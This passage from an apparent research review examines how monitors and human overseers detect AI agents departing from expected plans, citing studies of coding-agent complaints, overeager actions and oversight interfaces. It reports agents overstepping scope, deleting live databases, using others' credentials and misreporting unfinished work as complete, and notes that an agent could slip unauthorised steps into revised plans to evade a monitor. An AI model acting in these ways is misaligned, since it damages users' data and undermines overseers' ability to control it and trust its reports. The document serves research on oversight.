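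To test this, the researchers showed people two nearly identical maps side by side. The robot took a roundabout route on both, but one map offered more routes close to the expected straight line. People rated the robot's route as slightly more surprising on that map (8.23 out of 10, compared with 7.59 on the other). The result comes from 22 people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

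The researchers asked each participant to describe the route they expected, and excluded the 12 of 34 who didn't describe a straight line. Some of the 12 may have misunderstood the question, but others may have expected a different route, even on a simple map, and distance from the straight line would be a poor measure of their surprise.

Another of their experiments concerned legibility. Participants knew that a robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else. One group saw it take a winding route from which it could no longer reach the mail. Under older theories of legibility, this is strong evidence that the robot wants coffee, but 27 of 30 people concluded that it wanted neither. Another group saw it take a direct route towards the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal correctly. Apparently, if behaviour is odd enough, people reject the explanations they have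 and decide that something else is going on.

The paper also mentions an earlier suggestion that people are less surprised when they see the same inexplicable behaviour again. But the behaviour's distance from a fixed plan would stay the same each time.

### Matching a robot's path to a stated intent

In *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), Shaikh and Goodrich compared a robot's route with what a person wanted from it, rather than with an expected sequence of steps. The robot had to cross a map containing obstacles and enemies. Each route had scores from 0 to 1 for speed, stealth and safety, and the person's intent was a list of minimum scores. Their measure, the intent threshold margin, is how far these minimums must drop for the route to meet them.

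For example, suppose the intent sets minimums of 0.4 for stealth and 0.7 for speed. The method lowers both minimums in steps of 15% of their original values, so the first step brings them down to 0.34 and 0.595. A route with 0.35 for stealth and 0.60 for speed qualifies after one step. A route with 0.9 for both qualifies immediately, because the method doesn't penalize a route for exceeding the minimums.

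The researchers introduced the new measure because it is one-sided. They had previously used cosine similarity, which compares the balance between the scores. If the enemies moved away during the journey, the route became stealthier than requested, which changed the balance and could make the robot look for a new route even though the old one had improved. Ordinary plan distances have the same problem because they also count an unexpected improvement as a departure.

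In an online study, 47 people each ranked four routes on nine maps by how well they matched an instruction such as "go quickly". The average rank people gave a route had a correlation of 0.91 with the rank predicted by the measure, and 0.82 with the size of the margin. Individual participants' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.71 with the predicted ones. Averaging over 47 people removes most of their disagreements, but an agent may have only one overseer, for whom the 0.71 figure is more relevant.

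People agreed most about which route was best. On every map, the median participant ranked the measure's top route first. They agreed less about the order of the others, and on two of the nine maps they ranked the route predicted to be worst above the one predicted to be third, on average. This weaker agreement about the lower ranks matters for a monitor, because its threshold has to separate small departures from large ones.

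The four routes on each map were also deliberately spread from best to worst, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Cosine similarity produced the same ranking on eight of the nine maps, so the study can't show that the new measure is closer to human judgement. Participants knew the instruction and judged how well each route met it, not whether the route surprised them.

### Evidence from software agents

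No published study seems to have adapted Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment to software agents by asking people to label an agent's calls and then trying to predict the labels from plan distances. Researchers have studied the two parts separately. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using commercial agents, including Operator and Manus, and found that mismatches between the agents' behaviour and users' mental models were one of the main barriers to using them well. It did not measure the size of the mismatches. Pochampally and colleagues recorded students' surprise at an extra file, but they did not measure a distance either.

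*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans written by people for the same web tasks, but nobody rated how surprising the differences were. Abdelwahed and colleagues designed their measures of plan similarity to match the intuition of someone who knows the domain, but they say only that the measures "arguably" do so.

A language model might be able to stand in for the human observer. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote 20 short scenarios about robots and asked 100 people whether an observer would find the behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately confusing. GPT-4 did very well on the same questions, but its answers became unreliable when the researchers added irrelevant details, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible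 robot" in print too small for the observer to read. GPT-4 is several generations old and current models may be harder to mislead, but they would still need testing against the reactions of real overseers.

Two lessons from the robot studies probably apply to software agents: the order of actions can matter even when the actions are the same, and surprise depends on the agent's alternatives. The fitted models are much less likely to carry over. The delivery robot had only five kinds of action, whereas the agents in Ma and colleagues' app tasks used around 200 functions. None of the robot studies tested a departure confined to a single function argument, such as an email with the right wording but the wrong recipient.

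People also think about software tasks in larger steps than agents take. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* has a separate category for cases where one human step corresponds to several steps in the model's plan. An overseer who expects the agent to "file the invoice" doesn't care whether that takes three calls or six, but the extra calls count as departures under most distances. Even in the driving study, the researchers had to match some actions in the two models by hand before comparing the plans.

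Finally, the participants in the driving study watched every action because they had to label it. Most overseers see only the result of a run and perhaps a short summary. They can't be surprised by a strange action they never see, so their reports of surprise would be an incomplete test of any distance measure.

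## Which departures do people object to?

Surprise and objection don't always go together. Some of Pochampally and colleagues' students remarked with surprise on a harmless schedule file. A programmer whose agent ignores the same instruction for the third time is likely to complain without being surprised. Complaints that users make while they work are the most direct evidence of what people mind, because no researcher prompted them. Ratings by people hired to judge an agent's runs are less direct, since the raters had nothing at stake. Many published violation rates are based only on a rule or a language model's judgment, without complaints or human ratings, so they reflect what researchers thought people would mind.

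### What programmers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for complaints in 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, drawn from 1,639 public code repositories. An episode counted only if the programmer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass by the same model kept the 16,118 that the quoted evidence supported. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

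Two researchers read samples of the episodes and developed a codebook of seven forms. An episode can have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | Adding endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
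| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Calling a feature complete when it fails on first use |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | Writing a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blaming a stale cache for errors in the code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | Changing the slides' format when asked why one slide was landscape |
| Malformed commands | 2.9% | Using syntax that the command line doesn't accept |

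Programmers most often complain that the agent ignored something they had already said. Tang and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the constraint violations to a failure to follow a clear instruction. These instructions are in the conversation, so a monitor could include them in its reference, whereas a log of past runs usually wouldn't contain them. In some cases, agents kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them not to. A monitor that pauses the agent too often could provoke the same complaint.

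Several of the other forms are hard to detect by comparing tool calls. An agent that writes faulty code or declares a broken feature finished may have made exactly the calls the programmer expected. Even a perfect measure of distance from the plan would therefore miss many of the problems these programmers complained about.

Going beyond the request accounts for only a tenth of the episodes. Agents typically took a question as permission to change something, as with the slides, or took a narrow task as permission for a larger one. But they do this more often than the complaints suggest. About 1,640 episodes involved a complaint about going beyond the request, while about 2,060 of the candidates that GPT-5.4 discarded described an unrequested action that drew no visible complaint. By that count, programmers objected to about 44% of the unrequested actions. The true share is probably lower,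 because the model was told to ignore unrequested actions that nobody complained about. Programmers who didn't complain may still have disapproved, since they may have undone the change by hand or missed it.

The mix of complaints also depends on how people work. Constraint violations made up 49.5% of episodes when programmers used an agent from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger jobs, and 32.3% when they used one in a code editor. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per turn fell, but constraint violations and misreporting made up a growing share of them.

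### How often do people object?

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from programmers who opted into a logging tool. An early release supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, and the September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of turns, meaning that they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something didn't work. They interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

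Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, roughly a ninth of the correction rate Baumann and colleagues found. The two studies count different things. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if it held up the programmer's work, and one episode can cover several complaints about the same problem. Baumann and colleagues' corrections include cases where users changed their minds halfway through, which isn't the agent's fault.

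The 46% also comes from labels assigned by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In a test on 100 prompts, the model matched human labels on whether the user was pushing back in only 79. Two people labelling the same 90 prompts agreed on that question in 85. If the model kept its test error rate across the full dataset and all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

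Much of the pushback concerns details. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is what the researchers call an expert nitpicker, who keeps the same goal and issues precise corrections. In the invoice example, such a user might well complain that the agent reworded the message to Dana in Run D. Even a genuine complaint about wording wouldn't make the message unauthorised. A monitor trained on every kind of pushback would therefore learn people's tastes as well as the limits they set.

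Users also object readily to plans. The call that ends an agent's planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than single actions. When an agent presents a plan, users can see what it intends to do and lose very little by stopping it.

These data may leave out the strongest objections, because the logging tool doesn't publish a session if the user gives up on the agent and abandons all its work. The users are also early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool.

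### Scope defined in advance

Qu and colleagues instead decided beforehand which actions would be out of scope and counted how often agents took them. They call an action overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a listed sensitive location, such as saved login keys or the user's command history. The deletion in Run C would count as overeager, but Run A's look in the invoice folder would not, because it changed nothing and the folder isn't on the list.

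Each of the 500 scenarios contains traps, which are automatic checks for particular out-of-scope actions, and a run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. To test the traps, the researchers first ran cautious, moderate and overeager scripted agents through each scenario. They kept a scenario only if the overeager agent triggered every trap that the cautious one did and at least one more, and if the task could be finished without triggering any.

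The table shows the share of runs that were overeager for the three models tested in all four products. The products' permission checks were switched off.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, was about 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which is designed to ask before it continues. Newer models have since replaced all three models, so the rates may be out of date, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat overstepping as a property of the model alone.

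The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the statement of scope comes from a separate set of 76 paired scenarios, with GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code. The rate also rose with the other two models, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A repeat of the MiniMax test without the scope statement, using a different random seed, gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the 500 scenarios, which also vary four other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, and no test of an individual feature found a statistically significant difference.

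A program gave all these verdicts, so the researchers had a person relabel 50 of the runs. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both sides had labeled at random, each at its usual rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published precision, recall and κ fit only one set of counts, in which the program flagged 29 runs, the person agreed about 22 of them, and both passed the other 21. They agreed on 43 of 50 runs, or 86%. The program flagged 58% of the runs and the person 44%, so chance would produce 0.58 × 0.44 + 0.42 × 0.56 = 49% agreement. This gives κ = (0.86 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.73, which is fairly good.

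All seven mistaken flags came from one type of scenario, in which an agent checks a condition and then acts after it may have changed. That type was also among the five most common kinds of overstepping in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so the overstepping rates for those products are probably somewhat too high. The person judged only whether an action was out of scope, so the κ isn't evidence about how much a user would have minded it.

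### Do people agree about which actions are risky?

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) has four versions of each task, which use the same tools but differ in how dangerous they sound and whether they are permitted. In one version of a task about a $50,000 invoice, the user asks the agent to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a budget log, but the log stays in an isolated test environment. In another, the request sounds like routine audit preparation but would have the agent enter a false amount in the company's real financial system. Both versions could produce much the same sequence of tool calls.

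People almost always agreed about written tasks like these. Four annotators independently labelled 100 groups, and any two of them gave the same answer about whether a version was safe in 99.5% of comparisons. The text included the facts that mattered, such as where the log would end up.

The annotators also scored each agent run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for the risk of its tool calls. On the risk scale, 3 meant no material risk and 0 meant likely severe risk. When two people rated the same run, their scores matched exactly in 91.5% of cases for risk but only 49.6% for helpfulness.

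The 91.5% agreement would mean little if almost every run were harmless. Suppose that two annotators each gave the safest score to 96% of runs, chosen at random, and the same other score to the rest. They would agree about 92% of the time by chance. If they gave the safest score to 80% of runs, chance agreement would be 68%, and an observed 91.5% would correspond to a κ of about 0.73.

Most runs in the study seem to have been low-risk. For 14 of the 17 systems tested, the automatic judge rated more than 90% of runs safe, even though half the tasks were harmful. The judge is itself a model, and its "safe" rating includes runs with possible mild risk, so these figures suggest that agreement by chance was high but don't establish how high.

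Counting scores one point apart as agreement raises the agreement rate for risk only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so nearly all the disagreements were by two or three points. With a pass mark of 2, a gap that large always means that one person passed the run and the other failed it. People therefore disagreed about whether a run was safe in about 8% of comparisons. If only 5% to 10% of runs were risky, there were about as many of these disagreements as risky runs. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people agree on which calls are dangerous, though they are good evidence that people recognise harmless ones.

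Helpfulness scores differed by two or more points in nearly a third of comparisons. This may be partly due to the question, because annotators rated how likely the run was to complete the intended goal, but a refusal could also count as helpful on a harmful task. The runs chosen for repeated labelling may also have been unusually hard to judge, since in a larger sample the automatic judge came within a point of the human helpfulness score 91.0% of the time.

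### Could a monitor have anticipated the complaint?

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used complaints from SWE-chat to test monitors. FeedbackTrace, one part of their benchmark AgentMonBench, contains 100 real sessions. In each one, the researchers traced a user's objection back to an earlier decision by the agent, then cut the record just before the objection. The monitor has to name the decision that the user should have had a chance to check and point to the evidence for it. In one illustrative case, the agent's clean-up may delete saved data that the user had asked it to keep. Two reviewers agreed on the correct answer for 93 of the 100 sessions.

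Another part, SilentSwap, contains departures that no user had complained about. The researchers took 100 software projects and made five changes to each, so that the program behaved differently from its documentation but still passed all its existing tests. For example, a program that should give credit only for exact answers might accept answers with a similar meaning. For every change, the researchers wrote a test that the original program passes and the altered one fails, which proves that the program's behavior changed. The monitor receives the documentation and the altered code and has to find where they differ.

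Sun and colleagues tested eight models in two main ways, with the original material and with a version that groups related evidence and links it to its sources. The table gives the best score by any model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FeedbackTrace: naming the decision | 0.513 | 0.518 |
| FeedbackTrace: citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 |
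| SilentSwap: explaining how the behaviour changed | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| SilentSwap: locating the changed code | 0.560 | 0.708 |

Language models graded the answers for naming the decision and explaining the change, while a program calculated the scores for citing evidence and locating the changed code. At best, a monitor pointed to some of the right evidence in 61 of the 100 sessions. Organising the evidence raised the eight models' average FeedbackTrace scores by about 0.05 for naming the decision and 0.06 for citing evidence. In SilentSwap, it raised the score for locating the changed code by about 0.15, but the score for explaining the change by only about 0.03.

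The models did worse on longer records. When three of them worked from the original material, the average share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 0.667 for the shortest third to 0.422 for the longest third. With organised evidence, the share for the longest third was 0.530.

Complaints in ordinary use would probably be harder to anticipate, because the researchers kept only complaints that the earlier record could explain and left out unrelated new requests and ordinary mechanical errors. Every session also contained exactly one decision worth raising, so these scores measure whether a monitor finds it but don't show how often the monitor would bother a user unnecessarily.

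SilentSwap also illustrates a limit of complaint data, which include only the departures that people noticed. A user who relies on the existing tests has no reason to object to any of its 500 changes, although some would matter a great deal to anyone who used the results.

### Comparing kinds of departure

How often people complain about a kind of departure depends on both how often agents do it and how much people mind. Tang and colleagues kept programmers' swearing in their examples because they regard its intensity as a sign of severity, but their codebook has no scale for it. The nearest substitute is the damage the agent did. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the programmer was extra effort or lost trust. The table covers the 1,372 episodes in which the agent damaged something, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

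| What the agent damaged | Episodes | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The code or task in hand | 1,040 | 1 |
| The rest of the project | 254 | 4 |
| Settings or software environment | 29 | 1 |
| Systems outside the project | 49 | 5 |

About 10% of the damage to outside systems was hard to reverse, compared with 0.1% of the damage to the code in hand. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is based on 11 severe cases. GPT-5.4 assigned the severity labels, and on a test sample its labels matched the human ones only 64% of the time.

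**Detours.** Nothing in these studies suggests that people much mind an extra search or a look in a folder, though the codebook has no separate category for such steps and users may not see them. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked for a change to an introductory file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. But those commands could have changed the computer, so this isn't evidence about steps in which the agent only reads information.

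Programmers object to extra edits, though these usually do no lasting damage. Among episodes with a recorded ending, programmers took over in 13.3% of those where the agent went beyond the request, compared with 5.5% across all forms of departure. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to put back, so the higher rate probably isn't a sign of greater anger.

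**Deletion.** The harshest reaction among the published examples came after an agent changed a login service's settings and destroyed existing users' data, then prepared a change that would have done it again. The programmer swore at it repeatedly and told it to make no more changes and only plan a recovery. Qu and colleagues also cite two public incidents. In 2025, an agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026, one from Cursor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup stored beside it. Valuable data was lost in all three cases. But agents also delete temporary files in ordinary work, and a user who can restore the email from Run C may be only mildly annoyed.

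**Use of others' credentials.** None of these studies reports how users reacted. Tang and colleagues don't count such cases separately. Qu and colleagues set traps to catch agents collecting passwords and keys, but the researchers, not users, decided that this was out of scope. When OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent for using a secret token to read Slack messages, a model judged that a reasonable user would strongly object. That seems likely, but it is the model's prediction rather than a user's reaction.

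**Outside communication.** The clearest evidence is still Pochampally and colleagues' study, in which all 20 students named the unconfirmed email to a professor as the riskiest part of the task. But they were answering a question about risk, and none of them had to deal with the consequences. The 49 episodes of damage to outside systems don't show how people react to outside communication specifically, because they include changes to cloud services, such as the login service above, and Tang and colleagues don't count messages to other people separately.

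This evidence supports only a partial ranking. People seem to object most strongly when an agent destroys something they can't get back, less strongly to extra edits, and least to steps that only read. Sending something outside without permission probably ranks near the top because nobody can undo it, but the evidence doesn't compare it directly with deletion. It also doesn't show where using others' credentials would rank. Most of the complaints come from programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their work, so people in other jobs may object more strongly to extra edits. A better ranking would require the same people to rate matched runs that differ only in the kind of departure, with equally valuable things at stake.

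## Can overseers say in advance what they expect, and notice when it fails?

A monitor needs a reference to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what was expected, and for most everyday tasks only the overseer can provide one. To do so, overseers must have expectations definite enough to write down. Their ability to notice departures on their own also matters, because researchers use people's reactions to decide which alarms are correct.

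### Before the run and after it

After a run, overseers can mistake a new judgement for something they expected beforehand. Suppose the overseer in the invoice example never considered whether the agent would keep the original email. After learning that the agent deleted it in Run C, the overseer may sincerely say, "I expected it to keep that." Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they foresaw it. The objection to the deletion is still legitimate. But a reference written before the run would not have mentioned keeping emails, so a monitor using it would have had no basis for treating the deletion as worse than any other extra call.

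People also change what they want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets the user edit its plan before it starts. Five of them asked for more items after seeing a menu. Suppose the plan had three calls, ending with a pizza in the basket, and the user then added two side dishes. The five-call run would have an edit distance of 2/5 = 0.40 from the plan, although the agent did what the user wanted.

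Some expectations form only when people see that there is a choice to make. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Day ticket prices varied by date, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. They probably had no opinion about which to use before they saw the prices.

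A distance measure could match what people expected before a run and still disagree with what they say afterwards. A fair test would record both by having people write down the steps they expect the agent to take and then label the actual run.

### What developers settle beforehand

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

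Prohibitions seem to be the easiest expectations to state. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Plans took more effort, and developers didn't always know how much detail an agent needed. One gave the example of asking for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent builds in that one stop, but the developer expected a setting for how long the stop should last and had left that out of the instructions.

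For a later experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues separated requirements, which people can list before the run, from assumptions, which affect the answer but are hard to foresee. In the aquarium task, the number of visits is a requirement. The agent may also assume that the family does or doesn't live in Washington State, and so whether it qualifies for a resident's price. A reference can include the requirements from the start, but people often can't add an assumption until the agent has made it.

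The developers rarely watched their agents work. When reviewing the result, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what happened in between. This is risky because only about a quarter of runs in Oota and colleagues' household tasks carried out the planned steps in order. Coding agents may follow their plans more closely, but developers can't tell whether they do by reading only the plan.

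### Does approving a plan improve detection?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an agent that wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. About half could edit the plan first and, independently, half could approve or correct each action before the agent took it. The study recorded people's predictions by asking everyone beforehand whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome.

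The trust figures below are calculated from the published results for the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans. The success rates are for runs in which nobody checked individual actions.

| Task | Supplied plan | Trusted the plan | Success without editing | Success with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% |
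| Television repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% |

Trust varied little between tasks, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Most people still trusted the plan. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that contradicted the request.

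Editing made a few of the currency runs succeed and some of the alarm runs fail, and these were the only two tasks where its effect on success was statistically significant. People who could edit the plans were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones, and they were less confident in the plans. The study therefore offers no evidence that involvement in planning improves detection or that it produces false confidence. It can't show the effect of approval alone, because everyone saw a plan.

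A plan also leaves many details unspecified. Of 717 runs with plans of the highest quality, 235 failed. In 48.9% of the failures the agent used a wrong argument, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and current models would probably make far fewer of both errors. But as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level argument error, whatever the model. In the invoice example, the overseer would approve "tell Dana", and the outside address in Run B would appear only in the call.

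People who check each action can catch such errors, but often don't. On the Japan trip, checking each action raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, so most still ended up with a wrong result.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants' success at stopping such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much. Planning together may therefore do more to prevent problematic actions than to help overseers recognise them. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether people could tell that a risky moment called for their judgement.

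### What people notice while watching

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 people using websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

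People tended to step in at the first unexpected action, for instance when the agent accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stepping in often protected them from a manipulation they hadn't identified. In 66% of responses after supervising the agent, people reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% after working alone.

It's less clear how much their supervision helped. The paper's text says people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising than when working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. Operator also did well by itself. In the first part of the study, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to consult the user on the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five, avoiding the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time. So some of the improvement is probably due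 to the agent.

Watching the agent also led people to compare fewer products. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website, thought the bags might be too small and said they wouldn't have chosen them. The agent's trajectory hadn't changed, but a researcher would have recorded a different judgement before and after the participant returned to the website.

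### What people miss when they check the result

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks despite a defect in the other two. A written brief listed all the requirements, and the instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. The experiment therefore tested whether overseers could use an explicit reference to judge the agent's work.

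They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk related to the requirements in only 40 and produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

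One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A requirement helps detect errors only if somebody turns it into a test like this one, and a monitor could do that even when the overseer doesn't think of it.

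People seem to pay closer attention after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Seeing their results halfway through may have helped more. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, though practice could also explain this. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed.

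In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some realised only in retrospect that they had stopped checking properly. One realised this after discovering that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. An overseer's account of how closely they supervised a run may therefore be unreliable until something visibly goes wrong.

### Would a better display help?

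In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A low plan distance could mislead an overseer in the same way, because an agent can choose sensible steps and still make an error in carrying one out.

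The third study tested an improved version of the requirements list, linked to the agent's detailed record. Another 12 people each judged four answers with the list and four with the ordinary record alone. They were right 77% of the time with the list and 73% without it. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the small improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct ones with the list. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it. But their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher with the list, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

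The green ticks on the list may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks. An explicit list of requirements is of limited use if overseers rely on the agent's own report to judge whether the run met them.

### The case for a plan and the case against

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents a long-established theory of how people supervise automated systems, in which the supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, and then watches for deviations. Without a plan, the supervisor has nothing definite to compare the machine's actions with. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave a more practical reason to plan: a problem may have thousands of solutions, and an agent left alone can make an important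 technical decision, forget it hours later, and make a different one. A plan can also reveal a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. Mittal and colleagues recommend that interfaces let users examine how the agent has interpreted the task and flag departures from what they expect. Chen and colleagues found that agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, which is the best experimental evidence for planning in advance.

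The opposing argument is that an open-ended task makes the plan obsolete almost as soon as the agent starts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that many of an agent's assumptions arise at decision points nobody can predict during planning. One participant switched to comparing several vendors when a restaurant's website had technical problems. An agent that kept to the original plan would have had a low measured distance from expectations but been less useful. Working on the plan can also do harm, as it did when people in He and colleagues' study edited a sound plan for setting alarms.

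These examples show that lists of steps go out of date, but other parts of an expectation can last longer. Somebody who adds side dishes to an order probably still wants it delivered to the same address and wants to be asked before the agent pays. An overseer could write the prohibitions and known requirements before the run and let the list of steps change during it. The monitor would measure how far the agent's actions depart from the latest approved version. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that users preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can force a restart. Three of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also asked for a clearer view of what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

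However, revising the reference creates a weakness. If the agent proposes the changes, it can include an unauthorised step, and once the overseer approves the new version, that step no longer adds to the distance. In He and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the people who couldn't edit the currency plan trusted it, although it failed every time. If an overseer accepted revisions that readily, the monitor would only be comparing the agent's actions with the agent's own latest proposal.

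## Do monitors that judge permission and consequence do better than distances?

A monitor can check whether the user authorised an action and what the action could damage, however ordinary or unusual the action looks. These checks don't require knowing which steps the overseer expected, but they usually require a judge, because no formula can determine what someone meant by a request like "tidy up my inbox".

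### Separate scores for deviation and consequence

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses a judge that gives each run two scores from 1 to 10. The deviation score measures how far the agent went beyond what the user asked for or allowed. The consequence score measures the impact of those unauthorised actions alone. The table shows part of each scale.

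| Score | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent stays within the request, or only proposes more | No unauthorised action, or none with any effect |
| 4 | A minor extra change it doesn't mention, or a moderate one it does | Deleted work that version history can restore |
| 7 | A result substantially different from the request | Destruction that is hard to reverse |
| 8 | A broken explicit limit, or work destroyed so that the task counts as done | Changes to what look like live systems |
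| 10 | Defiance of the instructions, with its extent concealed | Catastrophic and irreversible loss |

Telling the user about a reversible change can lower the deviation score but has no effect on the consequence score.

These scales suit the invoice example better than most of the distances do. Run A scores 1 on both because the judge is told to accept searching and reading. Run D also scores 1 on both because the judge is told to treat the wording of a message as a trivial detail. Run B gets a 9 for consequence because it emails a third party. The deletion in Run C would get about 7 if no copy of the email exists, and less if the user can restore it. As with a qualitative distance, this works because people decided beforehand what matters. But the instructions describe general kinds of damage, so the overseer doesn't have to foresee every tool. The judge still needs to know that the address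 in Run B belongs to an outsider and that nobody approved it.

Lim and Neo tested three coding models by continuing 100 real sessions from SWE-chat. They cut each session at a natural break, and another model then played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, steering the session towards one of three situations: the agent's login fails and a colleague's is accessible, a file the agent has to change is locked, or the user only asks questions. They ran one audit for each combination of model, situation and session, 900 in total.

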